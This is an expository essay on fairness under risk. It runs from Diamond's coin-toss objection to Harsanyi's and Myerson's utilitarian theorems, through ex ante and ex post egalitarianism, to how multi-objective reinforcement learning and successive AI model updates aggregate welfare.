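Myerson's first theorem supports utilitarianism only if people have no good moral reason to let timing matter. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a case that suggests they have one. Suppose Xenia and Yuri have equal claims to one indivisible good, worth 10 units to either. An official can give it to Xenia outright or toss a fair coin for it. Either way, one person ends up with 10 and the other with nothing. Many people still think the toss is better, because it gives Yuri a fair chance.

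At least one court has taken this view when lives were at stake. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

A linear rule cannot strictly prefer the toss. Such a rule maximises a weighted sum $W$ of expected utilities, so the value of the toss is

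$$W(\text{toss}) = \tfrac12 W(10, 0) + \tfrac12 W(0, 10).$$

The average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them. If the official gives the two claims equal weight, the toss is exactly as good as giving Xenia the good outright.

The rule may still select the toss to break this tie, as would the rules with "egalitarian tie-breaking" that Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) describe. But Diamond wanted much more than a tie-breaker. If the good were worth 10.1 units to Yuri, an equal-weight rule would give it to him with certainty, because under that rule even the smallest difference in value outweighs Xenia's claim to a fair chance.

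Other rules have the same difficulty. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, derive the indifference from symmetry and statewise dominance, the condition that a prospect is better if its result is better in every possible state. If (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good results, the toss cannot be better than either. Even a rule that gives great weight to equality must therefore be indifferent between the toss and either result if it evaluates only results.

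### Harsanyi's theorem and Myerson's

Diamond was objecting to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's ranking of lotteries does too, and that this ranking respects unanimous preferences. It follows that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

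The proof is short. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Social value $W$ therefore depends only on the list of expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages everyone's expected utilities, and under the axioms it also averages the social values. For any two lists $u$ and $v$, this gives

$$W(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) = \lambda W(u) + (1-\lambda)W(v).$$

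Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. If one person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, society must also side with that person, so the weights can all be positive.

Myerson needs no social ranking. His choice function does not rank the points it passes over, and its definition allows choices from different sets to conflict. Linearity connects these choices, as the ranking does for Harsanyi. Prettenthaler (2008), in *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms*, links the two frameworks by showing that a function that always picks the top of a ranking like Harsanyi's is linear, ties aside. Someone who denies that a group can have preferences of its own can therefore reject Harsanyi's premises, but still has to answer Myerson's argument.

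The economist Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's sum is really utilitarian, because its utility numbers reflect attitudes to risk and need not measure how much a person benefits. Mongin and Pivato think further axioms could make the numbers measure benefit, but the theorem alone does not. The same doubt applies to Myerson's sum, which uses the same kind of utility.

### Replies to Diamond

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's case tests whether those standards suit social decisions.

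Harsanyi had a better reply, based on the randomness of life. Nobody chose their genes or their parents, so in a sense Yuri had the same chance as Xenia, before birth, of being the person who would get the good. Harsanyi asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

Epstein and Segal respond with an example in which two people are identical except that one has green eyes and the other blue, and one of them must go to war. If society already had a rule that green-eyed people go, the chance assignment of eye colour served as the lottery, and a further draw would add nothing. If society is still indifferent about whom to send, it should draw lots. Epstein and Segal therefore agree with Harsanyi that natural chance can replace a coin toss, but not that chance is worthless. The drawback of their answer is that someone must decide when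 people had equal claims, and their model does not settle this.

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) reports a different defence, by the philosopher John Broome. If fair chances matter, then Yuri is better off losing after a fair toss than losing without one, and his utility should reflect this. Suppose the fair chance is worth 1 unit to whoever loses. The toss then leads to (10, 1) or (1, 10), so a utilitarian can strictly prefer the toss, which totals 11, to giving the good to Xenia outright, which totals 10.

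Including how a result came about in its utility preserves the weighted sum but undermines the argument from timing. When Myerson averages two feasible sets, he assumes that a result is worth the same to Yuri whether the parties agreed on it before or after the uncertainty resolved. Without that assumption, the averaged set no longer describes what an early agreement offers. There must also be some limit on what utility can include, because otherwise no choice could violate the axioms.

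Peitler gives three explanations for the coin's appeal that are consistent with the axioms. People may value the public procedure itself, so that a winner feels better about a prize that the loser could also have won. An indifferent arbitrator needs a way to break the tie, and drawing lots is the obvious one. Drawing lots also stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, a point the judge in the Holmes case mentioned too. To exclude the effects of the procedure, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

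The secret coin is a good test of the intuition and will weaken it for many people. Peitler holds that fairness requires equal consideration for each person, not equal expected results. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which advertises that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. But those arbitrators usually judge which side has the better claim, whereas in Diamond's case the claims are equal.

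### Equal chances or equal results

Tossing a coin for Diamond's good doesn't reduce total expected welfare, but the toss between $A$ and $B$ is harder for an egalitarian because equal outcomes there require both people to give up expected welfare. Xenia and Yuri both prefer the early plan, worth (9, 9) before the toss, to equal shares of (6, 6) after it, even though the plan is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

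Whether the early plan is egalitarian depends on what should be equal. Ex ante egalitarians favour equality between people's expected utilities. Ex post egalitarians assess how equal each possible result is, then average those assessments. The simplest measure for both views is the utility of the worse-off person.

| Prospect | Equally likely results | Expected total | Ex ante: lower expected utility | Ex post: expected utility of whoever ends up worse off |
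|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia gets the good | (10, 0) in both cases | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for the good | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) in both cases | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared luck | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Early plan for $A$ and $B$ | (0, 18) or (18, 0) | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Equal shares of $A$ and $B$ | (6, 6) in both cases | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The ex ante Pareto principle requires society to prefer a prospect if everyone expects to do better under it. Ex post egalitarians violate this principle twice in the table, by preferring the compromise to the toss and equal shares to the early plan. Myerson used the first comparison to suggest that people would choose the toss. Prettenthaler doubts that any true egalitarian would call the toss's results equitable.

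Ex ante egalitarians respect the Pareto principle but violate dominance. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help high latitudes and harm low ones or do the reverse, and an egalitarian would judge either result much worse than no change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, even though it is certain to make things worse. Similarly, in the table, this egalitarian prefers the toss to the compromise but regards both possible results of the toss, (10, 0) and (0, 10), as worse than (4, 4).

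Ex ante egalitarians may also abandon their own plans. In an example from Prettenthaler, a society has adopted a building programme and faces a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Without transfers, two people will have utilities of (500, 1000) if nothing happens and (1000, 400) after a disaster. With transfers, both will have 500 in either case. An ex ante egalitarian plans no transfers, because the expected utilities are then (525, 970) and even the lower one exceeds 500. But if the disaster strikes, the same standard favours transfers, since 500 is more than 400. An ex post egalitarian plans from the start to make transfers if there is a disaster, and keeps to that plan.

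Sticking to a plan is therefore a weaker requirement than linearity, and an ex post egalitarian can meet it. In the toss between $A$ and $B$, the ex post egalitarian chooses (6, 6) for each project, whether early or late, so timing makes no difference. Myerson's theorem excludes this position for another reason, which is that his rule has to choose from the set of *expected* utilities, where (9, 9) is available and (6, 6) is inefficient. If the utilities in that set were certain, the ex post egalitarian would also choose (9, 9). Myerson's framework represents a certain 9 for each person and an even chance of 0 or 18 by the same point, while ex post egalitarians deny that they are equally good. Efficiency among expected utilities is the ex ante Pareto principle, and much of the theorem's moral force depends on it.

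### Judging chances

Epstein and Segal develop the ex ante view. They keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for individuals, and for society they keep the Pareto principle and continuity. They replace the rest of Harsanyi's requirements for society with two conditions on prospects that society considers equally good:

- Mixture symmetry: a lottery that gives one prospect a chance of 1/3 and the other 2/3 is as good as the lottery with the odds reversed.
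- Randomisation preference: if some people strictly prefer one prospect and others the other, an even lottery is strictly better than either.

These conditions hold if and only if a quadratic function of expected utilities represents social value, where the function rises with each person's utility and favours mixtures. For two people with non-negative utilities, a symmetric example is

$$W = k(x^2 + y^2) + 2xy, \qquad 0 \le k < 1.$$

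At $k = 0$ this ranks prospects by the product of utilities, and as $k$ approaches 1 it approaches the utilitarian ranking. With $k = 1/2$, giving Xenia the good scores 50 and the toss scores 75. Because the function is quadratic, its value traces a parabola as the odds of a lottery between two equally good prospects vary. The two ends of the parabola are at the same height, so it is symmetric and peaks at even odds.

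One objection is that the official will never stop tossing. If Xenia wins the first toss, a second toss would give Yuri another chance, while giving Xenia the good outright would not. Epstein and Segal answer that Xenia and Yuri no longer have equal claims once they have had equal chances, and that later decisions should take account of what might have happened.

They illustrate this with one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 units of utility to either person, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 units of utility to a person, and both together are worth 3. Suppose the official maximises the product of expected utilities. The best plan is to toss for health and give each person one unit of money, so that both expect 7 and the product is 49. If Xenia wins the toss, this plan gives her 12 and Yuri 2. An official who started afresh at that point would give Yuri all the money,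 because (10, 3) has a larger product than (12, 2). But if Yuri had won, the plan would have given Xenia 2 and Yuri 12. Taking both possible results of the toss into account, switching to (10, 3) when Xenia wins changes the expected utilities from (7, 7) to (6, 7.5) and lowers the product from 49 to 45, so the official keeps to the original plan.

This makes the ex ante view coherent over time, but the official has to know the history, which is unnecessary under a linear rule. Still, it is hard to see why a fair official should ignore who has already had a chance.

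### Judging results

Fleurbaey defends the ex post view by questioning the authority of people's early preferences. Before the toss for the good, Xenia and Yuri both prefer the toss to a compromise of 4 each. But one of them will lose, and that person would prefer the compromise if they knew they would lose. The official does not know who will lose, but an impartial official does not need to, because the final distribution will be the same whoever loses. Respecting the early preferences therefore puts preferences based on ignorance ahead of the informed preferences of the person who will be worse off.

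Economists distrust unanimity when people disagree about the odds. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one person gains 20 units and the other loses 10, and which of them gains depends on which of two states occurs. Each thinks the state that favours them has a 60 per cent chance, so both expect to gain 8. Their interests conflict, and they agree on the gamble only because they also disagree about the facts. Fleurbaey goes further by discounting unanimity reached before the outcome is known, even when everyone has the same beliefs.

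He still follows early preferences when everyone will share the same result, since the risk then cannot create inequality. Combined with dominance and the Pareto principle for riskless prospects, this leads to what he calls expected equally-distributed equivalent criteria. Applying one means replacing each possible result with the utility level that society would consider just as good if everyone had it. By dominance, this does not change the prospect's value. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the prospect's value is the expected level.

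One such criterion uses square roots to find the equal level:

$$e(x, y) = \left(\frac{\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}}{2}\right)^2.$$

Under this formula, (10, 0) is only as good as 2.5 units each, so the compromise of 4 ranks above the toss. Shared luck is worth 5 and ranks above the compromise, as both people would want. An ex post criterion that simply averaged the sum of square roots would rank the compromise above shared luck, even though neither prospect creates any inequality.

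In the toss between $A$ and $B$, the formula selects (3, 12) from $A$ and (12, 3) from $B$. Each person expects 7.5 units, and whoever loses the toss still gets 3. An ex post egalitarian can therefore give up some of the equality of (6, 6) for larger expected gains.

A different kind of case causes more trouble. Suppose Xenia and Yuri each have 2 units, and Xenia can exchange hers for an even chance of 5 or nothing. The exchange raises her expected amount to 2.5 units, and Yuri keeps 2 whatever happens. Yet it lowers the social value from 2 to about 1.92, because the two end up unequal whether Xenia wins or loses. Fleurbaey's argument about ignorance does not help here, since nobody knows whether the final distribution will contain a 5 or a 0.

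He proves that if society must approve every such gamble, where some people share an equal risk and the others face none, then by dominance it must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. This seems a stronger argument for utilitarianism than the early plan for $A$ and $B$, which is certain to leave someone with nothing. The unaffected people may even be dead, so an egalitarian might have to consult the utilities of past generations before approving a risk today. Fleurbaey replies that people have reason to worry if a gamble could leave them worse off than their ancestors, and he compares this with principles of sustainability. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines which criteria in Fleurbaey's class can ignore the dead. Besides the utilitarian form, only a special multiplicative form can, and it allows any degree of aversion to inequality but restricts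 the range of individual utilities.

### Holding both views

Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, compare the two views through an impartial observer, a device from Harsanyi's work. The observer imagines having a probability $z_i$ of being person $i$. An ex ante observer values a lottery at

$$\sum_i z_i\,\varphi_i(\text{expected utility of } i),$$

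where each $\varphi_i$ is an increasing function. An ex post observer instead applies a function $\varphi$ to the utilities in each result, finds the equal level as Fleurbaey does, and averages only then. The main difference is therefore whether the observer averages over luck before or after allowing for inequality.

Each observer satisfies a different version of the independence axiom. Grant and colleagues prove that, with three or more people and enough variety in their preferences, only a utilitarian observer satisfies both sets of axioms. This resembles Myerson's first theorem, where requiring the two standpoints to agree also leaves only a weighted sum. The result gives egalitarians a reason to choose one standpoint, but not to give up equality.

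Some economists prefer a mixture. If we average the two egalitarian columns in the table, the toss scores 2.5, giving Xenia the good scores 0 and the compromise scores 4. This ranking fits Diamond's intuition and also places equal results above an equal chance of having nothing. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the faults of both views, and this one does. It ranks the toss above an outright gift with equally good results, and it ranks the compromise above the toss even though both people prefer the toss.

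Experimental subjects seem to mix the two standards as well. In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013) added risk to the payoffs in dictator games, in which one person decides how much to give another. Neither equal chances alone nor equal results alone could explain what people gave. Those who gave more without risk were also more likely to equalise chances when there was risk.

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden (2013) had participants take risks and then studied how people would redistribute the earnings. Many participants considered only the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Impartial spectators and people with their own money at stake showed the same pattern. Many also treated inequality caused by luck differently from inequality caused by different choices.

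Myerson's model cannot represent that last distinction, because a feasible set does not record who chose to take a risk. But the distinction does not clearly favour the ex ante view. Fleurbaey points out that people affect their expected utility by choosing which gambles to accept, but do not control how those gambles turn out. If responsibility means disregarding what people control, an evaluator should disregard differences in expected utility and still compensate for bad luck.

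## Averaging before or after aggregation in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A complete run is called an episode, and its total reward, often with later rewards discounted, is called the return. The goal of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that has a high expected return.

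If the agent works for several people, each step can produce a separate reward for each of them, so its designers need a welfare function $W$ that turns a list of returns into one number. A weighted sum is the simplest choice, but it can neglect some people. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) imagine a delivery company whose agent completes more deliveries overall while service to some addresses gets worse. The engineers raise the rewards for those addresses, but the agent then neglects others. Many researchers therefore use non-linear functions, such as the smallest return or the product of the returns.

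The designers also have to decide whether to average before or after they apply $W$. Let $G$ be the list of returns from one episode, which depends partly on luck, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the expected value. The literature distinguishes two criteria:

- Scalarized expected returns, $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$: average each person's return over all possible episodes, then apply $W$ to the averages.
- Expected scalarized returns, $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$: apply $W$ to the returns from each episode, then average the results.

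The two criteria can be called, more plainly, the welfare of expected returns and expected welfare. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), the first is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning and the second in game theory. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates how much the two can differ with an example in which one policy earns 50 per cent more than another on both objectives in expectation, yet its scalarized return is zero in every episode.

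The order of averaging and aggregation makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but it does matter for the minimum. Suppose each episode begins with the fair toss between $A$ ($2x + y \le 18$) and $B$ ($x + 2y \le 18$), and the agent sees the result before it divides the rewards. Xenia and Yuri's early plan, which gives everything to Yuri in $A$ and everything to Xenia in $B$, maximizes the welfare of expected returns at 9, but its expected welfare is 0. The policy that maximizes expected welfare gives (6, 6) in both cases, for an expected welfare of 6.

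The agent faces the same question as Xenia and Yuri did when choosing between agreeing early and waiting. If it maximises the welfare of expected returns, it chooses from the averaged set, as they did before the toss. If it maximises expected welfare, it can treat $A$ and $B$ separately, as they did after the toss, provided it can deliver each point without a further lottery. By Myerson's linearity theorem, ties aside, the two criteria lead to the same choices in every problem only if $W$ is a weighted sum. This connection is an inference from the mathematics. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) brings both criteria into one framework but does not cite Myerson.

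The same split occurs elsewhere in computer science. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) concerns where to put a facility when people's costs depend on its location, which may be chosen randomly. One objective is to minimise the highest expected cost, $\max_i \mathbb{E}[c_i]$, and the other is to minimise the expected highest cost, $\mathbb{E}[\max_i c_i]$.

### Choosing between the criteria

Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and balanced only on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disagrees, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is non-linear, and that we must use the welfare of expected returns instead. But non-linearity explains only why the two criteria differ. Which is fairer depends on whether we should judge fairness before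 or after the random outcomes are known.

A common guideline is to consider how often the policy will run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos a day, and cares about average power use and speed, with a patient who will undergo a treatment once. The guideline works for fairness only if the same people are affected each time. A hospital may treat a thousand patients under one policy, but a good average doesn't compensate a patient who did badly.

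The criteria also differ on whether an agent should randomise. In an example from Kim and colleagues, three actions give two people returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and $W$ is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which ranks outcomes as Nash's product does.

| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | (9, 1) | log 9 | log 9 |
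| Always (4, 4) | (4, 4) | log 16 | log 16 |
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | (5, 5) | log 25 | log 9 |

Under the first criterion, the coin toss is best, even though its result is always unequal. Under the second criterion, it is no better than either of its results, so an agent never needs to randomise. A weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because at least one of the lopsided actions always has a larger sum.

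### Equality in each round or in total

The problem also arises without uncertainty. If the agent divides $A$ today and $B$ tomorrow, equal shares each day give totals of (12, 12), while equalising the totals gives (18, 18), as when Xenia and Yuri carried out both projects. Applying $W$ to each step's rewards and adding the results is thus a third criterion, which Mertens and colleagues call returns of scalarised rewards. It agrees with the other two if $W$ is a weighted sum.

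All three give different results when there are several rounds and the outcomes are random. Suppose a fair coin decides between $A$ and $B$ on each of two days, and $W$ is again the minimum.

| Where the minimum applies | Division on day 1 if $A$ comes up | Possible two-day totals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day's rewards | (6, 6) | (12, 12) | 12 |
| Each episode's totals | (3, 12) | (15, 15) or (12, 12) | 13.5 |
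| Expected totals | (0, 18) | (18, 18), (0, 36) or (36, 0) | 18 |

The second row describes one of several equally good policies. The agent favours Yuri on the first day because $B$ may come up on the second. If $B$ comes up, the agent picks (12, 3) and both people finish with 15. If $A$ comes up again, the agent picks (9, 0) and both finish with 12.

Over many rounds, the difference between the last two criteria shrinks. If each day the agent gives everything to whoever has more to gain, both people expect 9 units a day. Over 100 days, each person will usually have more to gain on about half the days, and the worse-off person will have averaged about 8.3 units a day. An egalitarian who looks only at lifetime totals can therefore accept nearly utilitarian daily decisions, as long as opportunities favour each person about equally often.

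Lifetime totals also ignore when people receive their shares. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under one plan, the first country gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then the second country does. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 a month throughout. Both plans end with 40,000 doses each, but the first makes one country wait two months. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish several times at which one might check for fairness:

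- at the end (long-term fairness)
- at regular intervals (periodic fairness)
- after every step (anytime fairness)
- whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses (bounded fairness)

These checks can apply to running totals, so a later round can correct an earlier imbalance. Suppose $A$ comes today and $B$ tomorrow, and the score is the sum of two daily checks, each equal to the smaller running total. Equal shares each day score 6 and then 12, while giving each person one whole project scores 0 and then 18. Both plans score 18 in total, as do the efficient plans between them that end with equal totals. Any extra weight on the first check makes equal daily shares best, while any extra weight on the second favours the larger final totals. *Remembering to Be Fair* also considers judging a process by its worst moment, which would favour equal shares here.

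*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists how to combine welfare over time as an open problem. It suggests multiplying welfare across periods if its units are not comparable from one period to another.

Sometimes more than one timescale matters. Mertens and colleagues simulate a 30-day rota for three employees who share three tasks involving toxins. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus their skill, plus noise. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

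When the agent considered only daily doses, it left people on the tasks that matched their skills. The most skilled employee received about 17.5 a day from the worst task, which was below the daily limit but added up to 525 over the month. When the agent considered each month's total, it rotated people and kept everyone near 400, with some days over the limit. When it considered average monthly doses, it protected the two more skilled employees at the expense of the third. It treated the third even worse when it combined all three timescales.

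Somebody had to exceed the monthly limit. If we divide each employee's dose by one minus their skill, the three results add up to 105 every day, the total toxicity of the tasks, so equal doses would be about 13.5 a day, or 406 a month. The harm function flattens out above the limit, so further exposure adds little harm once somebody is well past it. This favours concentrating the harm on one person, which a rule based on the worst-off employee would not do. Mertens and colleagues also used a different algorithm for each criterion, with three training runs each, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

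### Why fair policies need memory

Standard methods of reinforcement learning rely on the Bellman equation, which breaks a long problem into single steps:

$$V(s) = \max_a \big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big).$$

The value of a state $s$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state $s'$, given the best available action. The equation leaves out past rewards because they add the same amount to every option and so can't change which one is best. This still holds if the welfare function $W$ is a weighted sum. If $W$ is non-linear, the welfare of past and future rewards together is not the welfare of the past plus the welfare of the future, and the best action can depend on what people have already received.

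Suppose the agent gave Yuri all of $A$ yesterday and has to divide $B$ today. If it remembers the totals of (0, 18), it gives Xenia everything, and they finish at (18, 18). If it ignores yesterday, it picks (6, 6), and they finish at (6, 24). Xenia then has half of the 12 she would have had from equal shares on both days. A plan to equalise totals is therefore risky if the agent may lose its memory halfway through.

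A less extreme welfare function can lead to the same mistake. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which welfare is 0.8 times the lower return plus 0.2 times the higher one. Two people have already received (10, 0), and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Judged on future rewards alone, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7.

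When chance decides who is ahead, a policy without memory can't reliably help whoever is behind. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, consider an agent that first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses one of the same two rewards to add to the first. The expected minimum is 4 if the agent has memory, because it can always reach (4, 4), but only 2 if it doesn't, because it chooses wrong half the time. In a similar example with $n$ people, Fan and colleagues show that no policy without memory can achieve an expected Nash welfare above $1/n$, while a policy with memory achieves 1.

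The usual remedy is to include each person's accumulated reward in the state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), which concerns risk in reinforcement learning, calls an optimal policy time-consistent if its remaining part is still optimal for the remaining problem. A policy that maximises expected welfare is time-consistent once the state includes these totals, because what could have happened on other branches doesn't affect the best choice on this one. The agent can therefore replan at any point without abandoning its original plan.

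The welfare of expected returns lacks this property even when the agent has a perfect record of rewards. If $A$ comes up in the single toss and the agent replans, it sees only $A$ and totals of (0, 0), so it abandons (0, 18) for (6, 6). Like Epstein and Segal's official, the agent would have to remember that $B$ had been possible to keep to its plan.

An agent that carries out its trained policy can avoid this problem. For a concave $W$, the best policy also maximises some weighted sum of expected returns, for the same reason that a separating line exists in the proof of Myerson's theorem. The agent can maximise that sum, randomising suitably among ties, and ignore past rewards. Vamplew and Foale note that memory can matter under this criterion too. Memory can help, for example, when the agent is not allowed to randomise, because it can use earlier chance events as a source of randomness.

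### What memory costs

An agent whose choices depend on past rewards must keep observing them after training ends. Vamplew and Foale point out that this can be difficult for robots, whose training may rely on thermal cameras or motion sensors that are too expensive to install everywhere. They suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but a prediction can hide which reward the agent actually received. In their example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), whether the agent had received (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent would again have to guess, with an expected minimum of 2, so it should take a safe option that always yields (3, 3) if it has one. The designers therefore need to know before training whether rewards will be observable later.

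Memory can also grow without limit. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a record of how well everyone is doing can be kept in finite memory only if it can take finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute it from the history. Running totals over an unlimited period do not meet these conditions. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving past allocations less weight as time passes. If people receive at most one unit per step and each step reduces the weight of the past by 10 per cent, nobody's remembered total can exceed 10. Discounting makes training easier but changes the standard of fairness, since somebody who lost out long ago eventually has no claim to compensation.

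The calculation can also be hard. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every problem, even when nothing is random. In their proof, the agent must give an indivisible item to one person at each step, so a good policy would solve an allocation problem already known to be hard. The Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximise, because a random policy can in effect give people fractions of an item. Having to learn about an unknown environment adds a further difficulty. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2022) derives a lower bound on the welfare an agent loses while it learns to maximise Nash welfare, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of people.

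Weighted sums avoid most of these problems, but not if people discount the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that in that case, no memoryless way of combining their rewards satisfies a set of plausible axioms. Suppose Xenia's discount factor is 0.8 per round and Yuri's is 0.9, and their weights start equal. Ten rounds later, a unit of reward for Yuri counts $(0.9/0.8)^{10}$, or about 3.2, times as much as one for Xenia. If the agent then replans with equal weights, it will depart from its original plan. Pitis proposes a scheme that tracks these changes in weight with one extra parameter per objective.

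### Algorithms and experiments

Fan and colleagues adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of the expected future reward from each action in each state. In their version, called Welfare Q-Learning, each entry $Q(s,a)$ is a list with one number per person. After $c$ steps, the agent picks the action that maximises

$$W\big(r_{\text{acc}} + \gamma^c\, Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the list of rewards so far. The table provably converges, though not necessarily to the best policy.

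They tested the method in a grid world where a taxi serves passengers on several routes, and in another where the agent collects three kinds of resources. In both, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum and beat a version that used the same table but ignored past rewards. In the taxi world, a simple policy that concentrated on one route for 227 steps and then moved to the next did almost as well. That policy did worse in the resource world, where the agent benefits from picking up whatever is nearby.

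Agents with memory have more situations to learn about, since the same state can occur with many different histories. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, addresses this by reusing each experience. After a real step, it computes what that step would have led to if the memory had contained something else, and it trains on those imagined cases too. In one test, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps, and the agent offers it to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than agents that trained only on real experience. It also did better in a simulation of bank lending, where the aim was to give two groups equal numbers of loans while making a 10 per cent profit.

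More recent methods can learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *FairDICE* (2025) did this for the welfare of expected returns, and Kim and colleagues extended it to expected welfare with their algorithm, AETDICE. They redefine the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises welfare:

$$\tilde r_t = W(r_{\text{acc}} + r_t) - W(r_{\text{acc}}).$$

These increments add up to the welfare of the whole episode, so standard methods work again once the state includes $r_{\text{acc}}$. For instance, if $W$ is the minimum, giving Yuri all of $A$ and then Xenia all of $B$ produces increments of 0 and then 18. But the recorded data must cover many combinations of states and past rewards.

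Kim and colleagues tested both criteria on a taxi that has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. Over 100 episodes, the agent trained on expected welfare consistently served both groups. The agent trained on the welfare of expected returns served only one group per episode, and which group it served varied. In one situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times by step 25. The agent trained on expected welfare then switched to the second group, while the other agent kept serving the first. In a separate maze task, training on the welfare of expected returns led to higher average returns, but the returns varied much more between episodes.

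They also tried intermediate criteria, which apply one concave function to each episode's returns and another to the averages. As they shifted weight from the first function to the second, episodes that served a single group gradually became more common. Designers who dislike both extremes can therefore choose how much inequality to allow within an episode in exchange for higher average returns, though the method doesn't determine the right amount.

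Siddique and colleagues trained sets of policies to suit different preferences, with and without memory. They measured the sets partly by hypervolume, which increases with the range and quality of the available trade-offs. In a resource-gathering task, hypervolume was 1.69 million without memory, 2.04 million with memory and 2.44 million with both memory and randomisation. In an advertising task with seven products, the scores were 10.45, 10.51 and 10.62 billion, with margins of error above 2 billion, so memory made no detectable difference. Hypervolume doesn't measure fairness, but memory also raised the welfare score in a third task, balancing populations of sea otters and abalone.

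The two criteria are easy to confuse. Siddique and colleagues describe Fan and colleagues as using scalarized expected returns, although Fan and colleagues explicitly chose the opposite order. Comparing results across papers requires checking whether each one takes the expectation before or after aggregation, because a policy that scores well under one criterion can leave somebody with nothing in every episode.

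## AI systems that aggregate preferences in successive updates

Developers usually release a version of an AI system, collect people's reactions and use them to train the next version. If people disagree about how the system should behave, each update settles part of the disagreement and the next update starts from the result, much as Xenia and Yuri can settle $S$ before they turn to $A$. Kalai's theorem suggests that developers who don't want the order of updates to matter should give people gains in a fixed ratio. But the theorem is about bargaining, and it applies to AI systems only if the updates meet its conditions. Kalai did not consider AI systems, so the following check is an inference from his theorem.

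### Kalai's conditions, one by one

The step-by-step axiom compares a feasible set with a larger set that contains it, so it only covers cases where options expand. New capabilities add options, but developers also remove some, for example when a new law forbids a behaviour. Suppose one version gives Xenia and Yuri (6, 6), the egalitarian choice from $A$, and a new law then leaves only $S$. Nothing in $S$ gives both of them 6, so the previous version cannot serve as a fallback. Somebody has to lose, and Kalai's axioms don't determine who. An egalitarian could lower both utilities equally until the result is feasible. Each person then loses 4.4 units and ends up with 1.6, which is the egalitarian choice from $S$. The egalitarian rule can therefore handle shrinking options if people accept equal losses as well as equal gains.

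The previous version must also be the fallback if people don't agree to an update. This requires that anyone who would do worse under the new version can insist on keeping the old one. Users seldom have that power, because a developer can retire the old version. If they lack it, an update may hurt someone even if it only adds options.

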